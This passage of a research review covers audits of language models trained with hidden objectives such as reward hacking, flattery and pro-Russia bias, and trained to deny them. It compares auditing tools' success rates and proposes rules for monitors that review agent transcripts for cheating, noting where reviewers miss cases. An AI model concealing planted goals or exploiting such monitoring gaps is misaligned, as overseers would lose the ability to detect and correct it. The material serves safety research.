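A more direct test is to hide a problem in a model and ask people to find it. Marks and colleagues did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue reward hacking (earning high ratings in ways its developers didn't intend) and to conceal this. Four teams that didn't know the objective then investigated the model, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

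This shows that people can succeed at such an audit, but four teams are too few to rank the tools they used. The same people also can't repeat the exercise, because they now know the answer. Later researchers therefore replaced the human auditors with AI agents, which can start afresh every time.

Sheshadri's team built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and a secret preference for Russia's interests. The team taught each behavior through either example conversations or documents describing it, and combined each method with two kinds of training against confessing. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, submitting ten guesses per run. The team counted a run as a success if any guess was right.

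| Tools available to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus unfinished text for the model to continue, with a helper | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus having the model write the user's next message, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus choosing the first words of the model's reply, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus any one of these three techniques, without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
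| Chat, plus summaries of conversations run by another auditing program | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus steering the model's activations toward honesty | 22.3% |

The techniques need no access to the model's activations. They were useless to an agent that had to come up with its own inputs, but adding a second language model to write many varied inputs made a large difference.

Tools that use activations did worse than the best of these. On models trained on documents, with the weaker training against confessing, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made little difference on models trained on conversations, and with the stronger training they lowered the success rate by three to four percentage points. SAEs and the logit lens helped little overall.

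One exception was a model that opposed AI regulation. The agent succeeded once in 16 attempts with chat alone and eight times with SAE features, which included features for regulation and criticism of government. But it succeeded 14 times with activation oracles and 15 times with each of two techniques that need only text.

Sheshadri and colleagues also found that agents often failed to use good evidence. For example, the summaries directly described one model's growing enthusiasm during a conversation, but agents mistook it for flattery. Agents that read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone, much as Kaur's practitioners spent less time on the task when they had charts. Models steered toward honesty confessed to things they hadn't done, which led the agents to pursue false leads.

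A stronger agent or a person might make better use of the tools. The ranking also depends on how the researchers planted the behavior, so they recommend testing tools on models trained in several ways.

*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) reports a much better result for features. The researchers planted three objectives, including promoting a fictional dessert brand called Lunaria Mousse. They removed the part of the model's activations that a dictionary of features from reference models could explain, and trained an SAE on the rest. They then ranked the SAE's features by comparing transcripts in which the objective appeared with transcripts in which it didn't, and the feature for the planted objective ranked first in all six runs. However, an auditor who doesn't know the objective would first have to find such transcripts.

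### Behavior that nobody planted

Karvonen's team tested activation tools on unexpected behavior that nobody had planted. Their software looks for odd responses to prompts, most of which come from real users, then edits the prompts to find the cause. In one case, the model Gemma 3 27B had to explain a function called with the numbers 10 and 2. In 26 of 30 responses, it described the result as a number from 2 to 9, when the correct range is 2 to 11. The function's inputs were named "max" and "min". When the software renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in 1 of 30 responses.

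The researchers turned thousands of these experiments into questions for another AI, Claude Opus 4.8. For each question, it read a transcript and a proposed edit, then estimated the probability that the edit would change how often the behavior occurred by at least 30 percentage points. In some trials it could also use SAE features, an activation oracle or a natural-language autoencoder. People did a similar task in the 2021 experiment, when they predicted the effect of covering part of a photo.

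None of the tools helped. On 1,294 questions about Gemma, they changed the AUROC by −0.012 to +0.004, depending on the tool and its settings, and every confidence interval included zero. The result was the same for a second model and for predictors from OpenAI and Google.

Opus used the tools' output, which sometimes led it to the right answer and sometimes misled it. The output usually mentioned both the behavior and the part of the prompt that might have caused it, but didn't connect them. The natural-language autoencoder's output explicitly stated the cause for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behavior.

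Karvonen and colleagues think the tools did better in earlier audits because a planted objective can show up as something that doesn't belong, such as a dessert brand in a conversation about taxes. The cause of ordinary behavior is usually in the prompt, where the predictor can read it. The tools might still be valuable when the transcript doesn't contain the cause, but nobody can check them in those cases.

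The paper also questions the usual defense of such tools, that they suggest hypotheses people wouldn't have thought of. It examines four cases in which researchers credited a natural-language autoencoder with the key idea. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because of faulty training data. Given only a description of the behavior, two older Claude models named the cause within their first three guesses at least 60% of the time in every case. Four cases aren't many, and whoever wrote the descriptions already knew the answers. The check is still useful, and anyone who credits a tool with a discovery could run it.

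### Six rules for designers

The older record and these newer studies suggest six rules. None of the experiments involved people supervising a deployed language model. The closest comparisons are Kaur's practitioners, who examined a simpler model, and the AI auditors.

| Rule | Main evidence | Tested on supervisors? |
|---|---|---|
| Show the whole range of activations or scores | The top sentences for BERT's neurons gave misleading labels | No, inferred from the older record |
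| Put a plain baseline beside the display | Random directions in BERT looked as meaningful as neurons | No, inferred from the older record |
| Ask for a prediction before revealing the answer | Borowski and colleagues' guessing task, and its AI version by Karvonen and colleagues | No, researchers used it to test displays, not to improve judgment |
| Offer an intervention | The packages that Transluce added, and the words swapped in Claude | Partly, with mixed results for learners and AI auditors |
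| Record what was searched | Anyone who browses enough units will find striking patterns | No, Docent does it but its benefit is unmeasured |
| Measure accuracy against a cheaper display | Kaur's 2024 experiment, and the comparisons by Sheshadri and colleagues and Karvonen and colleagues | Yes, on practitioners and AI auditors |

The first rule applies to transcript scores as well as to neurons. A supervisor who opens only the transcripts that CAISI's reviewers flagged with a confidence of at least 5 will see the clearest cases but not what the reviewers overlook. Including some transcripts with a confidence of 2, and some that no reviewer flagged, would help the supervisor judge what the reviewers miss and whether the cutoff is reasonable.

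To set a baseline, a tool could apply the same search to runs known to be honest. If the model finds "suspicious" behavior in 8% of those and 9% of the runs under review, the supervisor has learned very little. Geirhos and colleagues likewise used photos from different classes to set a meaningful zero for their similarity scores.

Making a prediction requires more of users than exploring an interactive chart, because they have to commit to an answer. Supervisors using a transcript tool could read a few runs and record whether the agent cheated before seeing the AI reader's verdict. This might prevent the shortcuts that Kaur's team observed, though that would need testing. Even if it didn't, the supervisors' answers would provide human labels for measuring the AI reader's accuracy.

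Interventions need controls. Steering produced the false confessions that misled the AI auditors, and an auditor could have exposed the problem by applying the same steering to a model without a hidden behavior. Lincroft's team notes another difficulty, which is that beginners can't tell whether an intervention with no effect is informative or badly set up.

A record should include the searches that found nothing. If each search has a 5% chance of producing a convincing false alarm, the chance of at least one in 20 independent searches is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Reporting only the successful search makes its result look much stronger than it is.

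The last rule has the best support, because the simpler option has often done as well or better. To apply it to transcript tools, researchers could plant cheating in a known number of runs, then give one group of reviewers Docent, another a keyword search and a third a random sample of transcripts, all with the same time limit. They should count the cheating runs each group finds and the honest runs it wrongly flags, and record the reviewers' confidence separately.

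### Where the comparison with image tools breaks down

In some ways supervisors are better off than the people who studied InceptionV1, because a transcript records what the agent wrote and did, whereas a synthetic image is indirect evidence about a unit. If a summary cites the command that deleted a file, the supervisor can read the command, so the greater danger is that the summary leaves something out.

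But the text may also be deceptive. The models in *AuditBench* had been trained to deny their hidden behaviors, whereas a curve detector in an image classifier responds to curves whether or not anyone is studying it. Researchers who study image classifiers can usually ignore deception, unless they suspect that the owner has tampered with the network. The risk of deception is also the best reason to keep working on displays of activations, even though they didn't help with ordinary behavior.

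Experiments are also harder to repeat. InceptionV1 gives the same activations every time it processes the same photo, but a language model can respond differently to the same prompt, so Karvonen's team collected 30 responses to each version. That is practical for short answers, but according to *Interpreting Agent Behavior (IAB)*, the description of a 2026 NeurIPS workshop, commercial agents now run for hours or even days. Rerunning such a task 30 times could be very expensive, and some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone for a second attempt.

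Problems in real use may also be much rarer than in the experiments. People in the image studies chose between two photos, and half of Karvonen's claims were true before filtering. Suppose instead that 10 of 10,000 runs involve cheating, and an AI reader catches nine of them but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It will flag about 109 runs, and only nine of them, about 8%, will involve cheating. A supervisor who trusts every flag will be wrong about most of the flagged runs, and one who gets used to false alarms may dismiss real cases.

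Finally, a supervisor may have to act while the agent is still working. A researcher could spend months studying ten curve detectors without the delay causing harm, but if an agent is about to delete a database, a faster display may be better even if it leads to slightly worse judgments. None of these experiments measured whether people intervened in time.
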